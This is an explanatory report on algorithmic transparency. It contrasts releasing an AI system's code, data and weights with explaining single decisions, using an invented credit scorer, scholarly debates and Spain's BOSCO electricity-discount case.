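# Disclosing AI code and training data versus explaining individual AI decisions

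## What it means to release a system and to explain a decision

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use a computer system, regulate it or live with its decisions should be able to find out how it reaches them. It applies to systems that score loan applicants, rank job candidates, filter posts or write text. An organisation can provide it in two main ways. It can release the system, which means giving outsiders access to the code, training data, weights or documentation. It can also explain a decision, which means giving an account of why the system produced a particular output for a given input, such as a score, a refusal or a paragraph of text.

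In this report, releasing a system means disclosing parts of it, such as its code or training data. The software business often uses "release" more broadly to mean launching a product, but a company can launch a chatbot to millions of people without disclosing any part of it.

Scholars of government make much the same distinction. In *State of the Evidence*, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) reviewed 41 documents on transparency in the public sector and found no settled vocabulary. One definition they discuss requires both disclosure and explanation, which Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University calls accessibility and explainability. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can obtain and inspect it, though access for independent experts is enough. It is explainable if the person it affects gets reasons a human can understand.

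A survey of 84 AI ethics guidelines, cited by Valderrama and colleagues, found that transparency was the most common principle. The guidelines often justify it on the grounds that it will build trust. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is, is a sounder aim than simply increasing trust.

### Written rules and learned rules

The material available to release depends on where the system's behavior comes from. In an ordinary program, people write the rules. A tax calculator applies the rate its programmers typed in, and anyone who can read the source code (the human-readable instructions from which a program is built) can find the line that sets it.

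In machine learning, by contrast, developers write a program that repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) trace the new risks of AI to the fact that its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules fixed in advance. The EU's AI Act draws a similar boundary: its definition of AI excludes systems that run only on rules defined by people, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes.

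A learned model has more parts than a tax calculator. Its source code usually comprises two programs, one that trains the model and one that runs it, and no line in either program decides a particular case. The training data are the examples from which the model derives its behaviour. The weights are the numbers it learns from those examples, and together with the code they determine its outputs. The documentation describes the system's purpose, data, tests and limits. One format is the model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell and other researchers proposed in 2019. It includes entries for the model's intended uses and for how well it performs on different demographic groups.

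Organisations can release any of these parts without the others, and what an outsider can do depends on which ones she gets. With the code and the weights, she can run the system on any input. With the code and the training data but no weights, she would have to repeat the training, which for a large model may cost more than she could raise. With only the documentation, she has to trust the developer's claims about most things.

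### A credit scorer

Consider an invented lender that scores loan applicants like this:

score = 40 + income in thousands − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years at the current address

The pass mark is 70. One applicant has an income of 32 thousand, one missed payment and two years at her address. Her score is 40 + 32 − 15 + 4 = 61, and the lender refuses her.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how credit scoring models are usually built. A lender collects a sample of past accounts, recording what it knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower later defaulted. Because most people repay, the hard part is finding enough defaults; a traditional rule of thumb is to have at least 1,500. The model builder can construct hundreds of candidate variables from these records. The builder keeps the ones that best predict repayment and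 uses a statistical procedure to give each a weight.

Suppose the invented lender released its system. The training data would be its past loans. The weights would be 40, −15, 2 and an unwritten multiplier of 1 on income. The source code would be a few lines that multiply, add and compare the total with the pass mark of 70, plus the script that fitted the weights. The lender's managers chose the pass mark themselves, based on how many bad loans they would accept.

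A credit manager could also have made up the same formula, and the two would look identical on paper. A critic who questioned the 15 points could then ask the manager for her reasons. If a procedure fitted the number, the reason is that it matched the past loans, so the critic will want to see those loans.

If the lender released the system, the refused applicant would receive the formula with its weights, the pass mark, the code, a file of past loans with the names removed, and a document describing what the scorer is for and how well it predicts. None of this would be about her specifically, though she could use it to recompute her score of 61. An analyst could also test the formula more broadly, for example by running a thousand applicants through it to see whether it turns away people who move often for work.

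If the lender explained its decision, she would receive a short statement about her own case. The lender might tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 15 points compared with an applicant who had missed none. This is a feature contribution, the share of a score credited to one input, measured against a stated baseline. Or the lender might tell her that without the missed payment she would have scored 76 and passed. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. If the missed payment was her bank's mistake, either explanation would show her what to dispute. But she would not learn how the lender treats anyone else, and she could not tell from the statement alone whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

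Real refusal notices tend to give less detail than this. The sample form in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, lists reasons for the lender to tick. They include length of residence, insufficient income for the amount requested and delinquent obligations to other creditors, so the form could cover all three inputs of the invented scorer. The applicant would learn which of them counted against her, but not the points.

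### Three sources of opacity

The scorer is simple enough that, once the lender publishes the formula, anyone who can do arithmetic can work out the explanation from it. Nobody can do this with most modern AI systems, and a distinction that the sociologist Jenna Burrell drew in 2016 helps to show why. As Valderrama and colleagues summarise it, an algorithm may be opaque because it is secret, because the people looking at it lack technical skill, or because the model itself is complex.

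Secrecy is the opacity that organisations choose. They withhold a system to protect intellectual property or state secrets, to comply with the law, to protect the privacy of people in the data, or to stop others from gaming it. Releasing the system removes this kind of opacity more or less by definition, but some of the reasons for secrecy remain. Past borrowers still have a claim to privacy over their loan records. And if the lender does not check how long applicants have lived at their address, someone who has lived there for two years and has seen the formula can claim seven and pass with a score of 71.

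Most people lack the technical skill to read code, so releasing it does not help them directly. Release can still help the applicant indirectly if a journalist, regulator or academic reads the code on her behalf, which is presumably why Grimmelikhuijsen's definition of accessibility refers to independent experts. This works only if such experts exist and take an interest, which is more likely for a national benefits system than for a small lender's scoring system.

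Even when nothing about a system is secret and the reader is an expert, its complexity can still make a decision hard to explain. A learned model may combine thousands of inputs through billions of weights, and no human chain of reasoning corresponds to what it does with them. Releasing the code, data and weights cannot remove this complexity. The best evidence is that developers already have all of this material, yet how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly. Outsiders given the same material start no better off, but they can experiment on the model, which may in time make it easier to understand.

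Explaining a decision addresses the opacity that remains after a system's code and data are released. An explanation reduces a complex model to a few factors, stated in plain sentences for readers without technical skills. It can also leave much of the system secret, since the lender can tell the applicant about her missed payment without publishing the formula. However, the applicant has to rely on whoever wrote the explanation.

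### From refusal notices to "algorithmic transparency"

The problem is older than modern machine learning. According to the Federal Reserve Board, credit scoring first appeared in the late 1950s, in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used it. Critics soon noticed that a points system can be both objective and arbitrary, a complaint Capon (1978) made in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*.

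In March 1976 the US Congress, in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, extended the ban on discrimination in lending to race, religion, age and other grounds, and entitled refused applicants to a statement of "the specific reasons" for the refusal. A clause near the end of the act preserves the power of courts and agencies to make a creditor disclose its credit-granting standards in a legal dispute. The statute therefore provides both forms of transparency, with an explanation for every refused applicant who wants one and a limited sort of release for litigants. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* still gives transparency in credit underwriting as one purpose of notifying applicants of a refusal. The later European argument about a "right to explanation" concerns the same kind of entitlement to reasons.

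The phrase "algorithmic transparency" came much later. Valderrama and colleagues found it in a 2012 paper by Gaffney and Puschmann about Klout, a service that scored people's online influence without revealing how. The phrase is often credited to a later paper, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska's 2016 study of algorithms in the news media. In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, Diakopoulos (2014) had already described obstacles to transparency, including trade secrets, the risk of manipulation, and the mental effort readers need to understand complex systems. He suggested that journalists instead reverse-engineer algorithms by studying which inputs lead to which outputs.

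American regulators took up algorithmic transparency in 2015. That February, Julie Brill, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, gave a talk at New York University titled *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms* (2015). Computerworld reported that by April the FTC had opened a research office whose topics included algorithmic transparency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, started an international campaign under that name the same year. According to EPIC (2017), its president told a UNESCO audience that knowledge of the algorithm was "a fundamental human right".

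In 2016, Diakopoulos and Koliska drew on nine focus groups with people from news organisations and universities to define algorithmic transparency as disclosing information about algorithms to allow "monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties". They also listed what an organisation might disclose: the people involved, the data, the model, the accuracy of its results, and the fact that an algorithm is in use at all. Nearly everything on that list falls under release, and little of it concerns the reasons for a single decision. Grimmelikhuijsen's 2022 definition gives release and explanation equal weight.

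### Transparency and accountability

Algorithmic accountability requires more than transparency, though writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Valderrama and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which those who run a system are accountable when they must describe and justify its use to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or the public, and can face consequences for misusing it. Transparency provides information for that process but cannot replace it.

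Even if the invented lender published its whole scorer and sent every refused applicant a perfectly faithful explanation, the formula would still take 15 points from someone who missed a payment while in hospital. She would know exactly how she was scored, but a regulator, a court or a complaints procedure would determine whether anyone had to reconsider the decision.

One can also pursue accountability with very little transparency. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan told Computerworld that inspecting an algorithm may reveal little about its consequences, particularly if it is complicated or the data behind it are unavailable. He preferred audits, which test the results. Without seeing any code, for example, an auditor can check whether people of all races are getting mortgages in all neighbourhoods.

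Valderrama and colleagues count such evaluations as a third mechanism of transparency, alongside disclosures and explanations. Others classify them as accountability, but the label matters little. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman offer a more practical test, which they call meaningful transparency. An agency meets it if the public knows enough to approve or disapprove of how its algorithm performs. In their view, an agency can publish its source code and still fail this test, or pass it without revealing trade secrets.

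## Deciding which kind of transparency a question needs

People who ask for transparency want different things. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts a developer, who wants to know whether the system works as intended, with a person the system has turned down, who wants to know whether she was treated fairly or how she could get a better result next time. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions of the word from different fields. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment use it to mean publishing whatever they need to get the same performance, while people who work on fairness use it to mean disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups. An organisation that promises "transparency" without deciding which of these it means can disclose a great deal of material without helping the person who asked.

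It is better to start from the person and her purpose:

1. Identify who is asking and what she will do with the answer. "Understand the system" is too vague. "Contest a refusal" is specific enough.
2. Decide whether her question is about one output or many. An explanation covers one. To find a pattern across many, someone needs records of many people or the means to run the system many times, and both usually require some release.
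3. Decide whether she is asking what the rule is or why the organisation uses it. The code and weights settle what the rule is. Only the people who chose it can say why, in person or in the documentation they left.
4. Find out who would write the explanation and what an honest one would cost them. If the cost is high, somebody independent needs enough access to check it.

| What the person wants to do | What she needs | In the credit example |
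|---|---|---|
| Contest a refusal | Explanation | She learns that the missed payment cost her 15 points and shows that her bank made a mistake |
| Get accepted next time | Explanation | She learns which change would take her to 70 |
| Find out whether a group is disadvantaged | Release | An analyst gets the formula and the applicants' records |
| Reproduce a result | Release | A researcher fits the weights again from the past loans |
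| Check that a refusal letter is true | Both | An auditor compares the letter with what the formula computes |
| Judge whether the system should exist | Neither is enough | The managers defend their decision to score people this way |

The standard reason for wanting an explanation is to contest a refusal. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also gives challenge and appeal as reasons a person needs to know how a system reached its decision about her. But an explanation helps most when she disputes a fact. If she accepts that she missed a payment but objects to losing 15 points for it, she needs to know more about the rule. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, note that even the scholars who proposed counterfactual explanations conceded this. Those scholars' one example of a counterfactual that helps someone contest a decision involves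 inaccurate or missing data.

### What a refusal letter leaves out

Suppose the invented lender's applicants fall into two groups. Members of one have lived at their current address for eight years on average. Members of the other, who might be recent immigrants or people on short leases, average three. The formula gives 2 points a year, so on this input the second group loses, on average,

2 × (8 − 3) = 10 points.

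Suppose two applicants each earn 20 thousand and have never missed a payment. One has lived at her address for eight years, so she scores 40 + 20 + 16 = 76 and passes. The other has lived at hers for three years, so she scores 40 + 20 + 6 = 66 and the lender refuses her.

Her refusal letter could be accurate. It might give length of residence as the reason, or say that two more years at the address would bring her to the pass mark. It might not mention the address, because earning another 4 thousand would also be enough. However it was worded, the letter would not tell her that people in her group start 10 points behind, because that is a difference between two group averages and a letter about one person includes neither. Someone who collected a few hundred letters might notice that length of residence came up more often in one group, but would have no letters from the people who passed.

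Publishing the formula helps but supplies only the 2. The 8 and the 3 come from applicants' records, and the analyst also needs to know each applicant's group, either from those records or from another source. The number of extra refusals also depends on how many people in the disadvantaged group score between 60 and 70, so the gap changes few decisions if hardly any do.

The gap also doesn't prove that the lender is being unfair. The lender may reply that people who move frequently are more likely to default, whichever group they belong to. An analyst could test that claim against the repayment records, but no file would show whether it would be a good enough reason to refuse them loans.

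### Readable rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about machine learning that people tend to treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of them.

A model is easier to follow if it is linear, monotonic and continuous, and has few variables. Linear means the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. Monotonic means raising a given input always pushes the output in the same direction. Continuous means small changes in the inputs never make the output jump. The invented score has all four properties, although the decision based on it jumps at 70. Anyone can work out in their head what the formula will do, which Selbst and Barocas treat as the minimum for understanding a model.

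Now suppose the lender found that borrowers who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer repaid more often, and added 5 points for it. (This is adapted from a real finding that employees who had installed such a browser stayed longer in their jobs.) The formula would be just as readable, but the explanation would baffle an applicant who missed out on the 5 points, and the lender might not know why the browser mattered either.

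Once people know what a rule is, they usually rely on intuition to judge whether it is acceptable. Sometimes this works well, as when researchers found that their model for predicting pneumonia complications associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew about asthma could see that something was wrong. The risk was lower because asthma patients went to hospital sooner and got more immediate care there. Selbst and Barocas ask what doctors would have made of the same result for skin cancer, which would have been strange but not obviously a mistake.

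People are also quick to find an explanation intuitive. In another well-known case, researchers found that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. This seems natural because wolves live in snowy places, but the explanation would have been equally convincing if the huskies had been the ones pictured in snow. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal it was and had to look it up.

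They conclude that one has to ask why a model's rules are what they are, and that inspecting the model will not answer this. The answer depends on the values and constraints its developers worked under, how these shaped the model, and how people use its outputs. A lender with a completely readable credit-scoring formula may therefore still need to explain why it chose that formula. It might have aimed for the fewest defaults or the highest profit, for example, and it can record which it chose and why. It could publish that record or keep it in case a court demands it.

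### When access changes nothing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten reasons why opening up a system may fail to make anyone accountable for it. Several concern the audience. Exposure does little to organisations that are immune to shame, and Ananny and Crawford think data brokers may be among them. Individuals have to find, interpret and compare the information themselves, and most don't have time. Professionals guard their expertise, so they may pretend to be open while withholding the important parts. Little good research confirms that transparency builds trust.

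An organisation that must share its records can do so unhelpfully, by printing them all and leaving critics to read through hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure can also expose vulnerable people to intimidation. Campaigners who consider only total secrecy or total openness may overlook a partial disclosure that would serve them better.

The remaining limits come from the technology. Even a system's makers may not understand how it behaves, though they can see all its parts. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the problem lay, despite having complete access to the system. Systems also change, so the full code and training data would show how one worked at a particular moment, but it might work differently a month later.

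Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system, at the people and institutions around the code, rather than inside it. Their list shows how disclosure can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. It may be most useful for checking, before choosing release, whether any reader has the time, skill and power to act on what they find.

### Pamuk's case for justifying the whole system

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that neither counterfactual explanations nor disclosure will give citizens what they need to decide whether an AI system used by government should exist at all. She judges each by who gains power from it.

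A counterfactual explanation makes a person better able to achieve her own goals. An immigrant who learns that she was refused a residence permit because she had too little savings can start saving. Defenders of counterfactuals value this because people cannot make long-term plans if an office they do not understand may disrupt those plans at any time.

Pamuk agrees that this is a benefit, but thinks it leaves people dependent on the state. The immigrant learns almost nothing about the reasons for the decision or the reliability of the system, so she has to take the advice on authority. Many different changes might reverse a decision, but the software typically offers only one or a few, and she cannot tell how its designers chose them. They may have chosen the change they think best for her, which is paternalistic, or the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which may ignore how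 hard it would be on her.

Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency whose algorithm tells parents to stop drinking, get mental health treatment and move house if they want to keep their child. In theory they could refuse. Pamuk acknowledges that a human social worker might make the same demands, but parents can argue with a social worker, and her advice is more likely to make sense to them. Parents who obey the algorithm also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the algorithm harder to reform. Selbst and Barocas had a related worry that counterfactual explanations shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

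Pamuk argues that disclosing code and training data mainly empowers experts. She makes the same criticism of technical methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Most citizens cannot use this material until someone interprets it for them. Officials often do not understand their own systems either, so they hire outside experts, many of them from the company that built the tool. Those experts decide what to simplify, what to leave out and what counts as bias, and the public cannot hold them to account. Pamuk still prefers disclosure to total secrecy because it can reveal errors.

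What she proposes instead is justification. To explain a decision is to say what caused it, whereas to justify it is to defend it by some standard. She lists five things that officials could justify. If a public loan agency used the invented scorer, they would be:

1. The individual decision: why it was appropriate to refuse this applicant.
2. The rule: why a missed payment should cost 15 points.
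3. The goal: why the agency tries to predict repayment and not, say, how much good a loan would do.
4. The training: how the agency fitted the formula to that goal, and how well the formula meets it.
5. The effects on society: who gains and who loses when the agency turns away people who move often.

Counterfactuals deal with the individual decision, and disclosure deals with the rule. Pamuk instead wants officials to concentrate on the system's goal, its training and its effects on society, which they can defend in ordinary language even when nobody understands the formula. She calls this a system-level justification. Officials would owe it to the public, who would judge it through hearings, the press and protest as well as the courts, as they do a new budget or a change to welfare benefits.

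Pamuk's most persuasive case is the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK after the pandemic cancelled exams. It was fairly simple and used no machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. A counterfactual explanation would have amounted to advice that those students work harder. A list of variables would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether it should have. The government did explain that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past years, and the public could connect those aims with the students who lost out. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both left their posts, even though, as Pamuk points out, the algorithm had broken no law. It is hard to say how much the government's justification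 contributed to this outcome, since students could already compare their grades with what they had expected.

Another of her cases is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, to use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke visas on that basis. Here a counterfactual would amount to a list of phrases to avoid, which would discourage students from speaking freely. Disclosure might reveal that verses from the Quran carried a lot of weight, but it wouldn't settle whether the context justified this. Pamuk would ask how the department defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts it used as training data, and how it weighed wrongful revocations against missed sympathisers. These are good questions, but the department gave students no evidence for its decisions, and a government that behaves like this is unlikely to volunteer a candid justification.

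### Replies to Pamuk

Pamuk's third case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a risk score to children referred to child welfare services in a Pennsylvania county. The county was unusually open. It published much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the screening centre at work. Experts then disagreed about the results. The designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores, which staff had reduced by distrusting the scores. Pamuk sees this as a case where disclosure fed an academic dispute but officials never publicly defended their choices.

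It could equally be an argument for disclosure, because the county's openness gave outsiders something to examine. If officials had only offered a justification, they would presumably have repeated the designers' claim that the tool made decisions more accurate and equitable, and critics would have had less to test that claim against.

*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) draws a general distinction between disclosure, where outsiders see the original material, and communication, where whoever holds the material describes it to them. Communication is easier to understand, but the organisation controls it. For instance, when the European Central Bank was pressed to be more open, it argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, and resisted giving access to the raw records.

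Busuioc and colleagues think AI policy makes the same substitution when it treats explanation as a form of transparency that can replace disclosure. The system stays secret, and its supplier, who has a large stake in the outcome, explains it. Different explanation methods can pick out different factors for the same decision, so the supplier can choose a convenient explanation. They found this problem in the EU's draft AI Act, which required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" but largely left suppliers to decide what that meant.

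Joshua Kroll and his co-authors are among those who doubt the value of disclosure, arguing that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Busuioc and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that journalists, academics and campaign groups can read the material on citizens' behalf and act as "fire alarms", alerting parliaments or regulators. If nobody acts on the alarm, Busuioc and colleagues blame weak accountability rather than disclosure.

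This is a strong reply to Pamuk, because a system-level justification is also a form of communication, in which officials would choose which effects to mention and how to describe them. Pamuk accepts part of this, since she thinks transparency helps accountability but is not enough for it. The main remaining disagreement is about who the experts are. Pamuk is thinking largely of contractors linked to the companies that sell these tools, and Busuioc and colleagues largely of reporters and researchers. Who is right will vary from place to place. Either way, officials who publish a justification should also release enough for someone else to test it.

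In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) suggest avoiding some of this trouble by sometimes using a model that people can interpret directly, even if it is less accurate. They think explanations of opaque models are of little value to policymakers. People can interpret the invented scorer directly, but the browser example shows that its owner might still have to justify it.

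Pamuk also says little about what an organisation owes the particular person it has wronged. Kim and Routledge's *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022) takes up that question for businesses. Companies ask people to consent to the use of their data, but a company that uses machine learning often cannot predict what it will do with the data, so the consent is incomplete. Drawing on Onora O'Neill's work on medical consent, Kim and Routledge argue that the company must give people grounds to trust it with the uses it cannot predict, such as being ready to explain itself afterwards.

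They derive two rights from this. Anyone the company harms should get a remedial explanation, because without one she cannot tell what needs to be corrected or who is responsible. Anyone whose data the company uses should be able to get an updating explanation, so she can decide whether to keep trusting the company.

Kim and Routledge's main example is the Apple Card. In 2019 Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, stated that it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think she should have received both a general explanation of how the system worked and a specific one of how her own details led to her limit. These explanations would have helped her, but they would not have shown whether women as a group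 were getting lower limits.

The argument is also weaker for governments. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, and a child-protection agency does not need parents' consent to investigate them. Still, parents who want to appeal need to know why the agency acted against them, and they cannot learn that from a public defence of the whole system.

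In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen raises a difficulty for justification itself. Experts notice things that other people do not, so if they may act only on reasons the public can follow, they lose the use of some of that expertise. Nguyen also takes seriously the danger that experts can cheat or act on their biases if nobody watches them.

Pamuk could reply that she mainly wants officials to defend goals and effects, which the public can judge without special training. But the justification she wants is meant to cover the whole decision system, including the people who operate it. In Allegheny, by one account, screening staff reduced racial disparities by distrusting the tool's scores. If they'd had to defend each of those judgements at a public hearing, some might have found it safer to follow the score.

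## Releasing and reading source code

Critics who want a system released usually ask for its source code first. Publishing files is easy, but for the release to be useful, the organisation has to choose the right files and show that they match the system that makes the decisions. Then someone has to read the code and test it on cases where they already know the right answer.

### Choosing what to release

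Source code rarely contains everything that determines a decision. Suppose the hypothetical lender's program compares each score with a variable called `pass_mark`, and the lender keeps its value, 70, in a separate settings file. If the lender published only the program, readers would learn that a pass mark exists but not what it is.

A usable release includes the settings, the build instructions, the developers' tests, and the names and versions of any outside software the program needs. It should also include the rule the program is supposed to carry out, such as a law or an internal policy. Without that rule, a reader can see what the program does but can't tell whether that is a mistake. If the program has since changed, someone who was refused in March needs the version that was in use then.

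The organisation should leave passwords and real people's records out of the release. It also has to decide who gets the rest. It could put the code on a public website, give it to one person under a confidentiality agreement, or let an auditor read it in the organisation's own offices. Confidential access may satisfy a critic who wants to check whether the program follows the law, but everyone else then has to rely on her account of what she found.

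### Matching the code to the running system

An organisation could publish one program and run another, perhaps by uploading last year's version. The usual way to check that the two match is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalising one letter changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

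Hashing the source code is not enough, because most programs do not run in that form. Another program, a compiler, first translates the source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions. The check works like this:

1. The organisation publishes the source code, the build instructions and the hash of the executable it runs.
2. An outsider builds her own executable from the published source code.
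3. She hashes her executable and compares the two fingerprints.

With ordinary software, the fingerprints will often differ even if everyone is honest. Compilers may write the date or the developer's folder names into the file, and different versions of a compiler produce different instructions. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who follows the build steps gets exactly the same file. Debian, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, has worked on this since 2013.

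If the fingerprints match, the published source code produces that executable. The outsider still doesn't know whether the organisation runs it. She can hash an app on her own phone, but she can't access a lender's server. An auditor could make a visit, preferably unannounced, and hash the file there. Alternatively, a security chip in the server can hash the software as it starts and sign the result, which is called remote attestation. Apple uses this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones. The outsider then has to trust the chip's maker, and she needs some assurance that her decision came from that server.

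An easier check is to rerun old decisions. If refused applicants enter their details into the released program and get different answers from the ones in their letters, something is wrong. A thousand matching answers would be good evidence that the released program is the same as the live one, though the live one might still treat the next applicant differently.

### Reading and testing a short program

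Imagine a regulation that gives an electricity discount to all pensioners and all large families, whatever they earn, and to anyone else with an income of up to €12,000. A programmer writes:

```
1  if income > 12000 then refuse
2  if pensioner then accept
3  if large_family then accept
4  if income <= 12000 then accept
5  refuse
```

The program stops at the first line that applies. A pensioner with an income of €13,000 qualifies, but line 1 refuses her before the program reaches line 2. Lines 2 to 4 follow the regulation, so someone who checked only that each ground for the discount appeared in the code would find nothing missing. Deleting line 1 solves the problem, because line 5 already refuses anyone who doesn't qualify.

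A careful reader might notice that lines 2 and 3 never affect the answer, since anyone who gets past line 1 has an income low enough for line 4. Testing would also find the mistake, but only if the tester tried a pensioner with an income above the limit, because a pensioner on €9,000 gets the discount from both the faulty program and the corrected one.

Here she can test every combination, because there are only eight. An applicant is either over the limit or not, a pensioner or not, and in a large family or not. The program gets three combinations wrong because it refuses applicants over the limit who are pensioners, in large families, or both. She should work out the eight correct answers from the regulation before running the program, so that its answers don't influence hers.

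### The BOSCO case

Something similar happened to applicants in Spain, although the public does not know which lines of code were responsible. The *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for households the law counts as vulnerable. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives its value as €85 a year for someone earning under €940 a month, and €137 for someone earning under €470. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the rules and made existing recipients reapply by the end of 2018. A program called BOSCO checked whether they qualified.

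The Supreme Court judgment that eventually settled the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), describes how BOSCO works. An electricity supplier enters the details of the applicant and her household. BOSCO reports whether she meets the requirements, and the supplier has to follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer authorities, but she has to guess why she was refused.

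Far fewer people got the discount than expected. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, published by the free-software campaign group FSFE, reports nearly 1.5 million approvals, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million people who qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) had reported 1.1 million out of a possible 5.5 million. The software explains only part of the shortfall, because some people never applied or gave up on the paperwork. Still, AlgorithmWatch reports that more than half a million applications were rejected.

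Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies, had built a web tool with the Spanish market regulator so that people could check whether they qualified. Thousands used it. According to *The Paradox of Efficiency* (Valdivia, 2022), an essay co-written by Civio's lawyer, some users reported that the tool had found them eligible but the government had refused them. Civio had in effect written its own version of BOSCO from the regulations, and its users were comparing the two. This is a good way to test a program whose code is secret, though a mismatch does not show which version is wrong.

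In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which handles disputes over access to government information, ruled that Civio should get everything except the source code. The council rejected the security arguments for withholding the code but accepted the copyright argument, according to El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*.

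The files that Civio obtained included a functional analysis, which sets out what the program should do, and a set of use cases, which describe how it should handle particular tasks. Civio used these documents to identify errors without seeing any code. It found that BOSCO was wrongly refusing widows and requiring large families to give a consent that the regulations did not mention. FSFE describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, although her status qualified her even if her income was above the limit. Civio reported the errors so that the government could fix them.

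Civio could not tell whether the program contained other errors. A functional analysis shows what the designers intended, but programmers can accidentally depart from it, so Civio went to court to get the source code.

A court in Madrid ruled against Civio in December 2021, and the National Court did so in April 2024. Both relied on copyright and on a report by a senior IT official at the industry ministry, which runs BOSCO. The report warned that an attacker could study the code to find an unknown flaw, and might then reach records of people's incomes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence, or break into other government databases. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* notes that the report also mentioned phishing and using the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio replied that the code should not contain the passwords to those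 databases, and that anyone could already copy the ministry's branding from its website.

The National Court also thought that keeping the code secret left people's legal protection intact, because the law still governed each decision and the courts could review it. But BOSCO's refusals come without reasons, so someone wrongly refused may never realise she has anything to challenge.

### What the Supreme Court decided

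On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio, treating government software as public information under the country's transparency law. Copyright and public security can justify restricting access, but only if the restriction is proportionate. The National Court had described the risks of disclosure without weighing them against the public's interest in seeing the code.

The Supreme Court thought this interest was strong. BOSCO's code is supposed to implement the regulations, and it determines who gets help that the law intends for vulnerable people. Spanish law requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, and the court held that this applies to automated decisions too. Since BOSCO outputs only a result, the reasons are in the conditions its programmers wrote. No independent authority was checking such programs, so the public depended heavily on access to the code.

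By the time of the hearing, Civio had accepted that copyright covered BOSCO. The court gave the copyright less weight than usual because copyright lets creators recover what they invested, and the government had created BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. The court added that the government could limit any remaining harm by making Civio promise to keep the code confidential or to use it only for certain purposes.

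The court could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried a security risk, but it considered how general that risk was. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any program more serious. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify secrecy, the right of access would never apply to source code, and parliament had not written such an absolute exception. The code also contained no applicants' personal data. According to FSFE, the court thought openness might even improve security, because officials who expect scrutiny have a reason to take precautions and outsiders can find flaws the officials missed.

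This is a good argument against refusing every request on the same grounds. An agency would have a stronger case for refusing if it could identify a specific danger in a particular program.

After winning, Civio reported that it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) describes Civio's plans to use the judgment against other public bodies that were refusing to comply, but does not report that the BOSCO code had arrived. The known errors are still those revealed by the early documents and complaints, not by the code.

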